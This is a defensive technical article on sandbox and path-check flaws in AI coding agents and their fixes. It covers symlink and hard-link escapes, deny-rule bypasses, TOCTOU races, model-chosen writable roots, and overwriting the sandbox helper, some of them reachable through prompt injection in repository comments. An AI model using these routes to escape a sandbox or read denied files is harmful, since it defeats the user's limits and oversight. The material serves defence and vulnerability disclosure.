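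The fault was in how Codex handled `apply_patch`, a command that takes a list of files and the changes to make in each. Although the model could request it as a shell command, Codex recognized the command and made the changes in its own process, without a sandbox, as the developer Bolin explained in *fix: run apply_patch calls through the sandbox*. Codex first ran `is_write_patch_constrained_to_writable_paths()`, which checked whether the sandbox settings allowed writing to every path in the patch. If they did, Codex applied the patch without asking.

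That function didn't resolve symbolic links, so a patch for `docs/setup.md` would have passed the check, and Codex would have written to the linked file with all of Ana's permissions.

Bolin considered tracing each link before the comparison, but saw two problems. The first was hard links. A hard link is a second name for a file, equivalent to the first, so it has no target to resolve. A program can see that a file has more than one name, but may have to search much of the disk to find the others. The second problem was the delay between the check and the write.

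Bolin's patch, pull request 1705, instead made Codex apply the changes in a separate process, which ran in the user's chosen sandbox like any other shell command. The agent program no longer had to work out where each link led, because the kernel follows a link before it applies the sandbox's rules and refuses the write if the real file is outside the writable roots.

This fix depends on the sandbox handling links correctly. Bolin tested that by hand on macOS and Linux, and left an automated test for a later change. His Linux test used Landlock, so the result may not apply to bubblewrap, the current default.

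A sandbox that grants write access by directory may still let an agent change a file outside a writable directory through a hard link that already exists inside it. But a cloned repository can't contain such a link, because Git doesn't record which names share a file.

Bolin committed the change on 30 July 2025, two weeks before JFrog published its advisory. MITRE's *Unsafe symlink following in restricted workspace-write sandbox leads to RCE* (2025) lists pull request 1705 as the patch and gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8. JFrog offered no workaround, so users had to update.

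### Deny rules that missed the real file

Deny rules can fail for the same reason. If the agent program checks only the path the model requested against Ana's rule, which denies reads of `~/notes`, then `shared/todo.txt` doesn't match and the agent reads the file she wanted to protect.

Claude Code has had two flaws that let symbolic links bypass its deny rules. The first, CVE-2025-59829, became public on 3 October 2025. According to OSV's *Claude Code permission deny bypass through symlink* (2025), the program failed to account for links when it checked the rules. The HackerOne user vinai reported the flaw, and Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.120. MITRE's *Claude Code Has Permission Deny Bypass Through Symbolic Links* (2026) describes a very similar flaw, CVE-2026-25724, which became public on 6 February 2026 and was fixed in version 2.1.7.

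Terra Security, a penetration testing company, found the second flaw and disclosed it on 1 January 2026, according to Terra Security's *The Industry Is Fixated on AI Finding Vulnerabilities*. The researcher's account, Terra Security's *When AI Becomes the Attack Surface*, says that many AI tools that search code for vulnerabilities were wrappers around Claude Code, running on the user's own machine. People deliberately use these tools on unfamiliar code, so the researcher asked what would happen if the code was malicious. A misleading comment could prompt the agent to inspect a particular file, and that file could be a link to one the user had denied it access to.

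Anthropic has not explained what the second fix covered that the first didn't. The first advisory describes a failure to account for links at all. The second describes a failure to "strictly enforce" the deny rules in `settings.json`, Claude Code's settings file. That wording suggests that some enforcement existed by then but had gaps, which it doesn't identify. The example in the second record, a link to a denied file, would fit either flaw.

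MITRE lists every version before 2.1.7 as affected, so the problem either survived the first fix, perhaps because the fix missed some of the tools that read files, or came back in a later release. Miggo's *CVE-2025-59829* reports that a search of Anthropic's public repository found no tag for 1.0.120 or any other 1.x version, so the code there doesn't help determine which happened.

Anthropic has since closed another gap in how Claude Code interprets deny rules. On macOS, `/etc` is a symbolic link to `/private/etc`. Before version 2.1.268, a rule denying access to `/etc` did not cover `/private/etc/hosts`, because the rule used the link and the request used the real path.

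Using Ana's files, the four combinations look like this:

| Ana denies | The agent requests | What the program must resolve | Claude Code fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| `~/notes` | `~/notes/todo.txt` | Nothing | None needed |
| `~/notes` | `~/shop/shared/todo.txt` | The request | 1.0.120, then 2.1.7 |
| `~/shop/shared` | `~/shop/shared/todo.txt` | Nothing | None needed |
| `~/shop/shared` | `~/notes/todo.txt` | The rule | 2.1.268 |

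A programmer who has just fixed the second row can easily get the third wrong. If the program replaces the requested path with the resolved one and leaves the rule as Ana wrote it, it compares `~/notes/todo.txt` with `~/shop/shared` and finds no match. The program therefore has to check both the requested path and the resolved one. It also has to decide what to do when it cannot resolve a path, which Cursor got wrong in CVE-2026-50549.

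A file can also reach the model without a call to the read tool. In Claude Code, the user can mention a file in a prompt or paste an image's path, a connected editor shares the open file, and the program re-reads files that change on disk. Each of these routes is another place where a programmer could forget about links. Anthropic now applies read-deny rules to all of them, even when the path goes through a link.

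The Codex developer viyatb-oai, in *feat(sandbox): add glob deny-read platform enforcement*, moved part of this work into the operating-system sandbox. Codex users can forbid reading by pattern, such as every file whose name ends in `.env`, a common place for passwords. On macOS, Codex turns the pattern into Seatbelt rules. On Linux, it searches for matching files before it starts the sandbox, then hides them from the command, along with the real files behind any matching links. If the search fails, Codex generally refuses to build the sandbox. (The exception is a missing search program, for which it has a substitute.)

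### The same mistake in Roo Code and Zed

Two open-source products had similar flaws. One was Roo Code, a coding agent that runs as a VS Code extension. Its users can list files in `.rooignore` to keep the agent from reading them, much like deny rules. In *Symlink-bypass of .rooignore leading to unintended file disclosure*, mrubens (2025) disclosed that an attacker who could change files in the workspace could get around the list with a symbolic link. Since version 3.26.0, Roo Code has checked the list both before and after following links, as Claude Code now does.

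The severity scores differ more than the flaws do. Both Claude Code flaws score 2.3, while MITRE's *Roo Code* (2025) gives the Roo Code flaw 5.5. The scores use different versions of CVSS, but the scorers also disagreed about the damage, rating the loss of confidentiality as high for Roo Code and low for Claude Code. Both ratings are defensible, because a file the agent is denied access to might hold an old log or the password to a production database.

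In versions of the code editor Zed before 0.225.9, the agent's tools for reading and editing files followed symbolic links out of the project, according to MITRE's *Symlink Escape in Agent File Tools* (2026). The tools also bypassed two settings for excluding files, including one named `private_files`, so private data could reach the model. The flaw, CVE-2026-27967, has a severity score of 7.1.

Brandt's *agent: Prompt for permission for symlinks outside the project*, which is probably the fix, makes Zed resolve the link and ask the user for permission if the real file is outside the project. The prompt shows the file's real location and replaces the usual approval prompt, so the user answers only once. If the settings already deny the tool, Zed refuses without asking. The MITRE entry mentions only the tools for reading and editing, but Brandt also changed those that copy, move, delete, list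 and save files.

Separate teams made this mistake in both kinds of check, and more cases have appeared since. In July 2026 the security company Wiz reported a link flaw in six major coding assistants (Mascellino, 2026, *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*). Teams probably keep making the mistake because programming languages make it easy. Their standard functions for simplifying and comparing paths mostly work on text, while their functions for opening files follow links unless the programmer turns this off. A programmer who doesn't think about links therefore writes a check that ignores them and a file operation that follows them.

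### Why agents can't simply ban links

An agent that refused to follow any link would be safer, but it would fail on many ordinary projects. A Python project often has a virtual environment, a directory with its own copy of the tools the project needs. On Linux and macOS, the `python` program in that directory is usually a link to one installed elsewhere. If the agent couldn't follow that link, it couldn't run the project's tests.

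JavaScript projects depend on links even more. The package manager pnpm uses symbolic links so that each package finds the right versions of its dependencies. It can also keep one copy of a package's files in a central store and hard-link them into every project that uses them. An agent that edits one of these files in place may change it for the other projects too, even though no symbolic link leads out of the workspace.

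Monorepos, single repositories that hold many related projects, use links to connect them. If a web shop in `packages/web` uses buttons from `packages/ui`, the package manager typically creates a link to `ui` where the shop's code looks for it. If a developer starts the agent at the top of the repository, both ends of the link are in the workspace. If they start it in `packages/web`, the same link leads outside the workspace, and a check that blocks such links will keep the agent from reading code the shop needs to run.

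The workspace can also be behind a link, for example if Ana keeps her projects on a second disk and reaches them through a link in her home directory. Codex needed several fixes to handle this. The project's *Commit graph* (2026) records a March 2026 fix for starting the Linux sandbox in a linked working directory, which followed an earlier fix for linked writable roots. Later, in *fix(permissions): fix symlinked writable roots in sandbox permissions*, viyatb-oai found that Codex was replacing linked directories with their real locations too early. Its permission checks then used one path and the sandboxed command used another, so legitimate commands and edits failed. The change keeps the original path for the permission checks and uses the real one when bubblewrap mounts the directory. It also adds tests for attempts to escape a writable root through a link.

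An agent can safely follow a link whose target is also in the workspace, as long as no deny rule covers the target and the link doesn't change between being checked and being opened. For links that lead out of the workspace, Zed's prompt keeps legitimate projects working, but each yes or no applies only once. In a monorepo with many such links, that could mean so many prompts that nobody reads them all. Ana could instead add the linked directory to the agent's permitted directories, but that would also give the agent access to everything else in that directory.

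The agent needs only read access to the targets of many of these links. It has to run the Python interpreter and read the button code, but it rarely has to change either. Claude Code's file tools are accordingly stricter about writing. Anthropic says that if the model tries to write to a path that is itself a link, the tools reject the write and direct the model to the link's target. The model can then request the real path, and the usual permission check applies to that path.

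## What happens when a path cannot be resolved

Canonicalization normally works only if the file exists and the program has permission to access every directory on the way to it. If Ana asks for a function that totals a shopping cart, the agent may try to write `src/cart/total.js` when neither the file nor the `cart` directory exists. In Node.js, `fs.realpath`, which resolves paths, then fails with `ENOENT` ("no such file or directory").

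Resolution can also fail because links form a loop, the user's account lacks permission to enter a directory, or a component in the middle of the path is an ordinary file. Each failure has its own error code, but programmers often write one handler for all of them, and that handler treats a file that doesn't exist yet the same as a path whose destination is unknown.

An agent that refused every path it couldn't resolve could never create a file, so each file tool needs a rule for paths that fail to resolve. If the rule is permissive, an attacker can bypass the check by making resolution fail.

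### A refusal that the error handler caught

Before July 2025, Anthropic's Filesystem MCP server resolved symbolic links and still followed some of them out of its allowed directories (CVE-2025-53109). Beber published the function responsible. After an initial comparison of the unresolved path, it worked roughly like this:

```
try:
    real = resolve(path)
    if real is outside the allowed directories:
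        raise "access denied"
    return real
on any error:
    parent = resolve(directory containing path)
    if parent is outside the allowed directories:
        raise "access denied"
    return path
```

The error handler in the lower half was meant for new files, and it resolved the parent directory instead. But the server also raised its "access denied" error inside the block that the handler covered, so the handler caught that error and continued as if the file were new.

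In Ana's cloned repository, `docs/setup.md` is a symlink to `/home/ana/notes/todo.txt`. The server resolved the link, found that its target was outside the allowed directory, and raised the error. The error handler then checked the link's parent directory, `/home/ana/shop/docs`, which was inside the allowed directory. It therefore returned the link's own path, and the server followed the link and opened `todo.txt`.

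A linked directory earlier in the path gave a different result. For `shared/todo.txt`, the parent directory resolves to `/home/ana/notes`, so the server refused the request. A second handler also caught this refusal and wrongly reported that the parent directory did not exist. A developer who tested only linked directories would have seen the server refuse them, and might have taken the message for a minor bug.

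The public record, OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), dates from 2 July 2025 and lists only one condition, a symbolic link within an allowed directory. An attacker could also put the link in a sibling directory that the server wrongly accepted because of the prefix flaw, CVE-2025-53110. Beber used the two flaws to write a file that macOS runs when the user logs in, so an attacker could use the faulty path check to run programs. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) lists 2025.7.1 as the fixed version.

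To correct the logic, a programmer can move the comparison out of the `try` block and let only one error lead to the parent directory:

```
try:
    real = resolve(path)
on "no such file":
    real = resolve(directory containing path) + file name
if real is outside the allowed directories:
    refuse
return real
```

Any error other than "no such file" now stops the operation, and no handler can suppress the refusal. The corrected function still has a gap, because a dangling link (one whose target doesn't exist) also produces "no such file". The function would treat the link's name as the name of a new file and approve it. If the link pointed outside the allowed directory and the program opened that path for writing in the ordinary way, the kernel would follow the link and create the target there. The Filesystem server now closes this gap when it writes the file.

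Searching a directory requires the same path checks as opening a file, because any entry may be a link. Eve (2026), in *iceener/files-stdio-mcp-server*, reports that the Filesystem server (about 2.8 million downloads a month) now resolves every entry in a recursive search and checks it against the allowed directories.

### A fallback to the unresolved path

Cursor's flaw, CVE-2026-50549, was simpler. Before writing a file, the agent program resolved the path to confirm that it was inside the workspace. When resolution failed, it carried on with the path it had started from:

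```
try:
    real = resolve(path)
on any error:
    real = path
if real is inside the workspace:
    write without asking
else:
    ask the user
```

If `path` is a link in the workspace, its unresolved form is inside the workspace, so the comparison passes and the write follows the link outside it. The fallback probably passed testing because it gives the right answer for a new file in an ordinary directory, the case a developer would try first.

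MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026) reports that resolution failed when the link's target did not exist or when someone had removed read permission from the path. Unix systems grant read and write permission separately, so a program may be able to write to a place it can't inspect.

If a path couldn't be resolved because its target was missing, the agent could only create new files outside the workspace. This is still dangerous when a shell startup file doesn't exist yet, because the agent can create it. If the path couldn't be resolved because of permissions, the agent could also overwrite existing files. MITRE's example is the helper program that runs Cursor's sandbox. After the agent replaced it, later commands ran without a sandbox.

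Cursor fixed the link flaw in version 3.0, released on 2 April 2026. Ravia had reported it together with CVE-2026-50548, in which the model chose a directory that the sandbox then made writable. Cursor didn't confirm until 1 June that 3.0 had fixed the link flaw as well, and the public record followed on 25 June. Neither Ravia nor MITRE describes the new code. The smallest fix would be to refuse in the cases where the old code fell back. Asking the user would be weaker, because the program hasn't resolved the real destination and couldn't show it in the prompt.

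| | Filesystem server, CVE-2025-53109 | Cursor, CVE-2026-50549 |
|---|---|---|
| Did resolution work? | Yes, and the comparison gave the right answer | No |
| What led to the error branch | The check's own refusal | A missing target or removed read permission |
| What the program then compared | The directory containing the link | The link's own path |
| Path it opened | Unresolved | Unresolved |
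| Fixed in | 2025.7.1 | 3.0 |

### Creating a new file safely

A sound procedure resolves the part of the path that exists and adds the rest afterwards. It starts from an absolute path in which any `..` is still in place:

1. Ask the operating system whether the last component exists, with a call such as `lstat` that doesn't follow a link in that position.
2. If it doesn't exist, set its name aside and try the parent directory. Repeat until something exists. Refuse if a name to set aside is `..`.
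3. Resolve what was found, which is the nearest existing ancestor of the new file. Refuse if resolution fails.
4. Add the names set aside, and compare the result with the canonical path of the workspace by whole directory names. Refuse if it is outside.
5. Write to the resulting path and discard the one the model requested.

Any error other than "no such file" in the first two steps also ends in a refusal.

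Step 1 uses `lstat` because the usual existence check in Node.js or Python follows links, so it returns false for a dangling link. A program that relied on that check would set the link's name aside as a new file's name, then approve the path. With `lstat`, the link itself counts as an existing entry, and step 3 refuses it because its target does not exist.

Suppose Ana's workspace also contains `lib`, a link to `/home/ana/shop/src`, and `today.log`, a link to `/home/ana/logs/today.log`, which doesn't exist. The agent asks to create three files:

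| Requested path | Nearest existing entry | Resolves to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `src/cart/total.js` | `src` | `/home/ana/shop/src` | Creates `/home/ana/shop/src/cart/total.js` |
| `lib/tax.js` | `lib` | `/home/ana/shop/src` | Creates `/home/ana/shop/src/tax.js` |
| `today.log` | `today.log`, the link itself | Nothing | Refuses |

Cursor's old code and the Filesystem server's would both have approved `today.log`, because the link is in a permitted directory. A new file in `shared` would reach step 4, where its path becomes `/home/ana/notes/plan.txt` and fails the comparison.

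OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, had three flaws of this kind in early 2026. GitLab's *CVE-2026-32055* (2026) describes one in which a link in the workspace pointed to a file outside it that did not exist yet. The first write passed the check and created the file. A second write would probably have failed because the link would then have resolved to an existing file. A test that is rerun without deleting its files can easily miss such a bug.

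A related flaw, which OSV's *GHSA-qcc4-p59m-p54m* (2026) covers, let OpenClaw's patch tool write through dangling links. Version 2026.2.26 fixed both.

OpenClaw's remaining flaw was in its check on bind sources, the directories on the user's machine that it attaches to its sandbox. According to GitLab's *GHSA-m8v2-6wwh-r4gc* (2026), a path could pass the check if it went through a symlinked directory and ended in a name that did not exist. Once that name existed, the path led outside the permitted directories. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25472* explains that, since version 2026.2.24, OpenClaw has resolved the path's nearest existing ancestor and then compared the result with both the permitted directories and a list of blocked ones.

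Refusing every dangling link blocks some legitimate work. A project may contain a link to a directory that the next build will create, and both the link and the directory may be in the workspace. OpenClaw's developers chose to work out where such a link would lead and allow it if the destination was inside the workspace. OSV's *GHSA-mgrq-9f93-wpp5* (2026) notes that valid links within the workspace still work after the fix. Resolving links this way takes more code than refusing them, because the program has to follow each link itself, including links to other links. If the program refuses a link, the agent can still request the target's real path.

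Some languages provide functions that can handle paths that don't fully exist. The `safe_join` function in the MCP toolkit calls Python's `resolve`, which by default resolves as much of the path as exists and appends the rest. It also follows a dangling symlink to where its target would be, so the boundary check that follows gives the right answer. But in this mode `resolve` also ignores most other errors, so a program that must refuse a path on a permission error has to check for that error separately.

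### The gap between check and use

Even a correct check is valid only at the moment it runs. When the program later opens the approved path, the kernel looks up every component again. If another process has replaced a directory with a symlink in the meantime, the second lookup can end at a different file. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race.

A coding agent may well have a development server or test runner going in the background, and the sandbox normally lets such a process create and rename links anywhere in the workspace. The gap between checking a path and using it often lasts less than a millisecond, but a hostile process can keep trying to swap in a link during that gap. If the program shows an approval prompt after checking the path, the gap lasts until the user answers.

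Programs make the race easier to exploit when they resolve a path and then don't use the result. Anthropic's Claude SDK for Python includes a memory tool that lets the model keep notes in files. MITRE's *Claude SDK for Python* (2026) records that the tool's asynchronous version confirmed that a path resolved inside the memory directory, then returned the unresolved path. A local attacker who could write to the directory could redirect a link between the check and the use of the path (CVE-2026-34452). The flaw appeared in version 0.86.0, and Anthropic fixed it in 0.87.0. The synchronous version never had it.

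Using the resolved path is safer because it contains no links that someone could redirect, but a process could still replace one of the real directories in it. The documentation for `safe_join`, which returns the resolved path, warns that its check for links is "point-in-time". Model Context Protocol recommends that servers whose files may change while they are running also open those files with `O_NOFOLLOW` or use the platform's own means of confining paths.

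The Filesystem server handles the race in its writing code, which Glama's *write_file* reproduces. After the path check, the server does this:

```
try:
    create the file, but only if nothing has that name
on "already exists":
    write the content to a new file with a random name beside it
    rename the new file over the old name
```

In the first step, the kernel checks whether the name is free and creates the file in a single operation, so no process can create a link there in between. If the name is taken, the server never opens the existing entry for writing. The rename replaces even a dangling link that got past the path check, leaving an ordinary file in the workspace.

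Miggo found that the write tool and the file-editing function were both vulnerable to the race before the patch. The new method replaces the original with a new file that has default permissions, so a script the agent rewrites can lose its permission to run.

Writing to a temporary file and then renaming it doesn't help if a process replaces the parent directory with a link. OpenClaw wrote files this way and had this problem at two points. OSV's *CVE-2026-32977* (2026) reports that a change to the parent directories could redirect the final move. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.3.11* reports that OpenClaw could write the content to the wrong place when it created the temporary file, before the guarded final step ran. OpenClaw fixed both in version 2026.3.11.

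GitHub's code-analysis tool CodeQL warns JavaScript programmers about this kind of race. Its *Potential file system race condition* guidance recommends using file descriptors instead of file names whenever possible. A file descriptor is a number that the kernel gives a program for a file or directory the program has opened. The descriptor keeps referring to that file or directory even if someone renames it or puts a link in its old place. A program can open the parent directory, confirm where it is, and create the new file relative to the directory's descriptor. Python has functions for this, but Node.js's standard file functions mostly take whole paths, so the method is awkward in JavaScript, which many agents use.

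Opening a file for writing usually creates or empties it immediately, so a program that opens a file before checking it may already have erased its contents. GitLab's *GHSA-x82f-27x3-q89c* (2026) describes a race in OpenClaw that could create or empty files outside the permitted directory before any new content was written. A program can avoid this by opening an existing file without emptying it, checking the descriptor, and only then changing the contents.

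Every operation that changes the disk needs this protection, and developers tend to add it one operation at a time. OpenClaw had already moved some of its file operations to descriptors when a researcher reported that others still checked a name and then acted on it. According to OSV's *GHSA-rm5c-4rmf-vvhw* (2026), the maintainers thought the report was too broad but confirmed the problem for deleting files and creating directories through the patch tool. They fixed both in version 2026.3.31.

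Three weeks later, version 2026.4.22 fixed the same race in a separate component that copies files to a remote sandbox (CVE-2026-44112). According to Corgea's *OpenClaw*, the component's write functions now reject unsafe links among the parent directories and any link as the last part of the path, and they work only below a fixed root. Corgea gives the flaw a severity score of 5.3, while OSV's *CVE-2026-44112* (2026) gives it 8.4 and rates the attack's complexity as low. That complexity rating seems to understate the attack's difficulty, since OSV rates the complexity of the March race in the same product as high.

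Reading a file is a separate problem because there is nothing to rename. The program can open the file, get its actual path from the operating system, and read from it only if that path is inside the workspace.

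## Sandbox roots set by the model

An operating-system sandbox avoids most path-checking mistakes because the kernel resolves each path itself. But the kernel enforces whatever policy the agent program sets, so if that policy makes the wrong directory writable, the sandbox will let commands write there.

Agent programs usually generate a new policy for each command:

1. The model requests a command and, in some agents, names the directory to run it in.
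2. The agent program chooses the command's writable roots.
3. It turns that list into rules for the operating system, such as a Seatbelt profile on macOS or a set of bubblewrap mounts on Linux.
4. It starts the command under those rules.

*codex-linux-sandbox* (git.halfakop.ru, 2026), a copy of part of the Codex source code, shows how Codex enforces the sandbox on Linux. Codex starts with the entire file system read-only and mounts each writable root as writable. It then makes protected subdirectories such as `.git` read-only again. A command can't loosen these rules once it is running, so the security of the boundary depends on whether the source of the writable roots can be trusted.

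In Codex, and later in Cursor, the same variable held the working directory and the sandbox root, so the root could be a directory the model had chosen. This mistake is easy to miss because in most sessions the model names no directory and the command runs at the top of the project. The working directory and the workspace are then the same, and tests pass even though one variable is used for both.

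### One variable for two directories in Codex

Letting the model choose where a command runs is useful. In a monorepo, for example, the tests for one package often have to run from that package's directory.

Codex also kept a record of the directory the user had chosen. An earlier change, *feat: make cwd a required field of Config*, stored it as part of the session instead of assuming that it was wherever the Codex process happened to be running. The same change added an option, `--cd`, with which the user can set it. But the functions that started sandboxed commands on macOS and Linux took only one directory. In outline, they worked like this:

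```
run_sandboxed(command, policy, cwd):
    roots = writable roots of policy, worked out from cwd
    start command in cwd, with writing allowed under roots
```

Code in this form is still online at docs.rs, a documentation site for the Rust programming language, in a package that appears to derive from Codex. The code is safe if every caller passes the session's directory, but Codex passed the directory from the model's request, which is unsafe.

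Tzanko Matev of Codetracer reported CVE-2025-59532, a flaw in Codex's sandbox. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025), Codex could treat a working directory generated by the model as the sandbox's writable root, even if it was outside the folder where the user had started the session. This allowed the agent to write files and execute commands anywhere the Codex process had permission. NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail* lists versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 as affected.

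Approval prompts gave no protection because the sandbox had moved to the directory where the command was about to write, so the command never had to leave it.

The sandbox still blocked network access, because that block doesn't depend on any directory. A sandboxed command could overwrite a file in Ana's home directory but couldn't send one to an attacker. But if the agent changed one of her shell startup files, that file could send data out the next time her shell ran it.

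Bolin, who had already written Codex's fix for symbolic links, committed the patch on 18 September 2025. His message, which appears in *codex-linux-sandbox* (2025), explains that the two functions took a single `cwd` although the command's directory and the sandbox's directory should be set independently. Miggo's *CVE-2025-59532* gives the names of the two new parameters:

```
run_sandboxed(command, policy, command_cwd, sandbox_policy_cwd):
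    roots = writable roots of policy, worked out from sandbox_policy_cwd
    start command in command_cwd, with writing allowed under roots
```

The model can still set `command_cwd`, but `sandbox_policy_cwd` comes from the session. Bolin also added a test, `sandbox_distinguishes_command_and_policy_cwds()`, which should fail if someone merges the two values again.

With separate parameters, the directory the model proposes has no effect on the sandbox policy, so Codex doesn't have to check it. OpenAI could instead have kept the single parameter and rejected any proposed directory outside the workspace, but that would have required another path check, which could also mishandle prefixes, links and races.

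Codex 0.39.0 fixes the vulnerability. According to the 19 September advisory, this version canonicalizes the boundary and checks that it is based on where the user started the session. Users of the Codex extension for code editors had to update separately to version 0.4.12.

Tests that changed directory with the shell's `cd` command would have missed this flaw. If the model includes `cd ../notes` in a command, the shell changes directory after the sandbox is in place, so the writable root stays the same. The separate directory parameter could move the writable root because Codex read it before building the sandbox policy.

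### The policy for Ana's files

The table shows which directory Codex would have made writable in six cases. It leaves out the temporary directories, which are writable in every case.

| Session directory | Directory the model proposed | Writable root before 0.39.0 | Writable root since 0.39.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/home/ana/shop` | None | `/home/ana/shop` | `/home/ana/shop` |
| `/home/ana/shop` | `/home/ana/shop/src` | `/home/ana/shop/src` | `/home/ana/shop` |
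| `/home/ana/shop` | `/home/ana/notes` | `/home/ana/notes` | `/home/ana/shop` |
| `/home/ana/shop` | `/home/ana/shop/shared`, a link to `notes` | `/home/ana/notes` | `/home/ana/shop` |
| `/home/ana/shop/src` | `/home/ana/shop` | `/home/ana/shop` | `/home/ana/shop/src` |
| `/home/ana/shop` | `/home/ana` | `/home/ana` | `/home/ana/shop` |

When the model proposed `src`, the old code made the boundary too narrow. A test started in `src` could not have saved a report in `/home/ana/shop/reports`, although Ana had given the agent access to the whole project. This failure had the same cause as the escape, but a developer might have noticed it long before anyone noticed the escape.

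A check on the text of the proposed path would not have caught `shared`, because its name is inside the workspace.

Under the old code, the model could gain excessive write access without an attacker. If Ana started the agent in `src` and the model reasonably moved up to `shop` to run the full test suite, it would have gained write access to the whole project. If the model had proposed `/home/ana`, her SSH keys and shell startup files would have become writable.

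Since the fix, a command can still run in `notes` and read files there, but the kernel blocks its writes. Codex can then ask Ana for permission.

The choice of working directory can still have side effects inside a correct sandbox, because many programs load settings from the directory where they start. Git, for instance, can run hooks from the repository it finds there. Anthropic says this is why Claude Code, in Manual mode, asks the user before running a command that changes to another directory and then runs git.

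### The same mistake in Cursor

On 19 February 2026, five months after OpenAI's advisory, Ravia reported the same flaw in Cursor (CVE-2026-50548). Cursor's terminal tool had an optional `working_directory` parameter. Commands ran in the project's top-level directory by default, but if the model set the parameter, Cursor added that path to the sandbox's list of writable directories without checking it.

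MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via agent-controlled working directory* (2026) gives overwriting Cursor's sandbox helper as the example of damage, as does the public record for the link flaw that Ravia reported at the same time.

A single write outside the workspace can remove the sandbox for every later command if it replaces the helper program. A process doesn't start out restricted, so the helper has to request restrictions from the operating system and then start the command under them. If the replacement skips that request, the kernel has no restrictions to enforce. The agent program calls the replacement in the same way and may still report that the command is sandboxed.

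The program that applies the sandbox should therefore be stored where no sandboxed command can write, whatever that command's policy. On macOS, Codex uses `sandbox-exec`, which Apple keeps on a protected system volume. On Linux, according to OpenAI, Codex uses the first `bwrap` program it finds on the user's `PATH`, the list of directories the system searches for programs. A Linux user should therefore not let the agent write to any directory on that list. Protecting the sandbox program would not have made Cursor's flaw harmless, though, because an attacker could still have changed a shell startup file.

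Cursor first rejected the report, then reopened it. Version 3.0 fixed both this flaw and the link flaw. NVD's *CVE-2026-50548 Detail* appeared almost three months later, so people who updated promptly were protected before the details became public.

Neither Ravia nor the public record explains how version 3.0 treats the parameter. According to the public record, the old sandbox granted write access to the command's working directory. Cursor's *Terminal* now states that sandboxed commands can read and write in "workspace directories". This suggests that Cursor, like OpenAI, separated the sandbox's writable area from the command's working directory.

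The official classifications make the two flaws look less alike than they are. GitHub filed the Codex flaw under improper input validation (CWE-20) and the Cursor flaw under path traversal (CWE-22), so a search for one class finds only one of them. It also scored them 8.6 and 9.3 under the same version of CVSS. Only two inputs to the scores differ. For Codex, GitHub assumed that the attacker already had some privileges and that the attack needed user interaction, while for Cursor it assumed neither. The assumptions for Cursor seem closer to the truth for both flaws, since in each case the attacker only has to get the model to read some text while the user is working normally.

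There is no sign that anyone exploited either flaw before the fix. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) lists exploitation of the Codex flaw as "none", and MITRE's record lists the same for the Cursor flaw. Both assessments date from within about a day of publication, so they are weak evidence about later exploitation.

### Who may widen the boundary

Some legitimate work requires access outside a single workspace root. Ana may want the agent to change both her web shop and a shared library in another directory, or her build tool may keep a cache in her home directory. Without a way to add directories, she would have to start the agent in her home directory or turn the sandbox off.

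A new sandbox root can come from the user, an administrator, the repository or the model. The sandbox exists to limit what the model can do, so a directory the model supplies must not widen it. A repository may come from a stranger, so any root it specifies needs the user's consent.

| Source of the directory | May it widen the boundary? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User | Yes | The `--add-dir` option in Claude Code |
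| Administrator | Yes, and an administrator may also limit the user's choices | Codex permission profiles |
| Repository | Only after the user has seen and accepted the directories | Claude Code's project settings |
| Model | No, but it may ask | Cursor's `working_directory` before 3.0, which broke this rule |

The agent program has to keep track of where each directory came from. Once it merges them into one list of paths, a directory that Ana typed looks the same as one from a prompt injection.

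### Roots chosen by the user

The user sets the first root by choosing the directory where they start the agent. The Codex fix relies on that choice, so it can't protect a user who starts the agent in `/home/ana`, which makes the whole home directory the workspace. Anthropic says that if a user trusts the home directory in Claude Code, the trust lasts only for the current session.

Codex users can add more directories with the `writable_roots` setting or, for a single session, the `--add-dir` option. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system, still in beta in July 2026, in which a named profile holds both the extra workspace roots and the rules that apply inside them. Codex applies the same rules to every root, so if a profile denies access to `.env` files, adding a shared library as a root doesn't expose the library's `.env` files.

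The profile's rules for subdirectories must stay within their root, and Codex rejects any that contain `..`. Several configuration files can add roots to the same profile. If an organization's file adds `~/code/server` and the user's file adds `~/code/mobile-app`, both become workspace roots. An administrator can restrict which profiles users may select. If the operating system can't enforce the selected profile, Codex refuses to run the command.

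Codex took a while to separate project roots from the working directory throughout its code. In April 2026, seven months after the security fix, a developer wrote in the *Commit graph* that Codex still used the active working directory as its "single implicit project root", and proposed modelling the roots separately. The developer didn't suggest that the model could exploit this. The profiles that OpenAI documented in July have an explicit set of roots.

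Claude Code has three ways to add a working directory: the `--add-dir` option at startup, the `/add-dir` command during a session, and the `additionalDirectories` setting. The file tools can then read the directory without a prompt, and edits there follow the same permission mode as edits in the project. Sandboxed commands can write there too.

Ana doesn't need to give that much access for a build cache. The separate `sandbox.filesystem.allowWrite` setting lets sandboxed commands write to a path without adding it to the file tools' working directories. Anthropic recommends this over running the build tool outside the sandbox.

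A directory added to Claude Code through the option or the command can also supply skills, commands and subagents, which are files that shape how the agent works. A directory listed in the `additionalDirectories` setting gives file access only, so the setting is the safer choice for unfamiliar code.

Cursor users list extra paths in `~/.cursor/sandbox.json`, which has separate lists for paths the agent may read and write and paths it may only read. Cursor's example gives write access to a directory of Docker settings and read access to a set of shared design files.

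A user who lets the agent write to a broad directory can allow the same damage as the two CVEs. Anthropic warns against making a directory writable if it contains programs on the `PATH`, system configuration or shell startup files, because other processes may run what the agent writes there. OpenAI gives a similar warning about build steps, package manager hooks and shared directories.

Protection for sensitive files doesn't always extend to added roots. OpenAI says Codex protects directories such as `.git` in every writable root. Claude Code's sandbox protects shell startup files such as `.bashrc` in the working directory, but Anthropic doesn't list them as protected in added directories. Ana should therefore add only the subdirectory she needs, not her home directory.

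In Claude Code, the `/cd` command changes a session's main directory instead of adding another one, and it asks the user to trust the new directory if they haven't worked there before. Codex added its own `/cd` command in version 0.149.0. According to *Working Directory Commands in Codex CLI v0.149.0* (2026), the command checks the target directory against the session's permission profile before it changes the sandbox.

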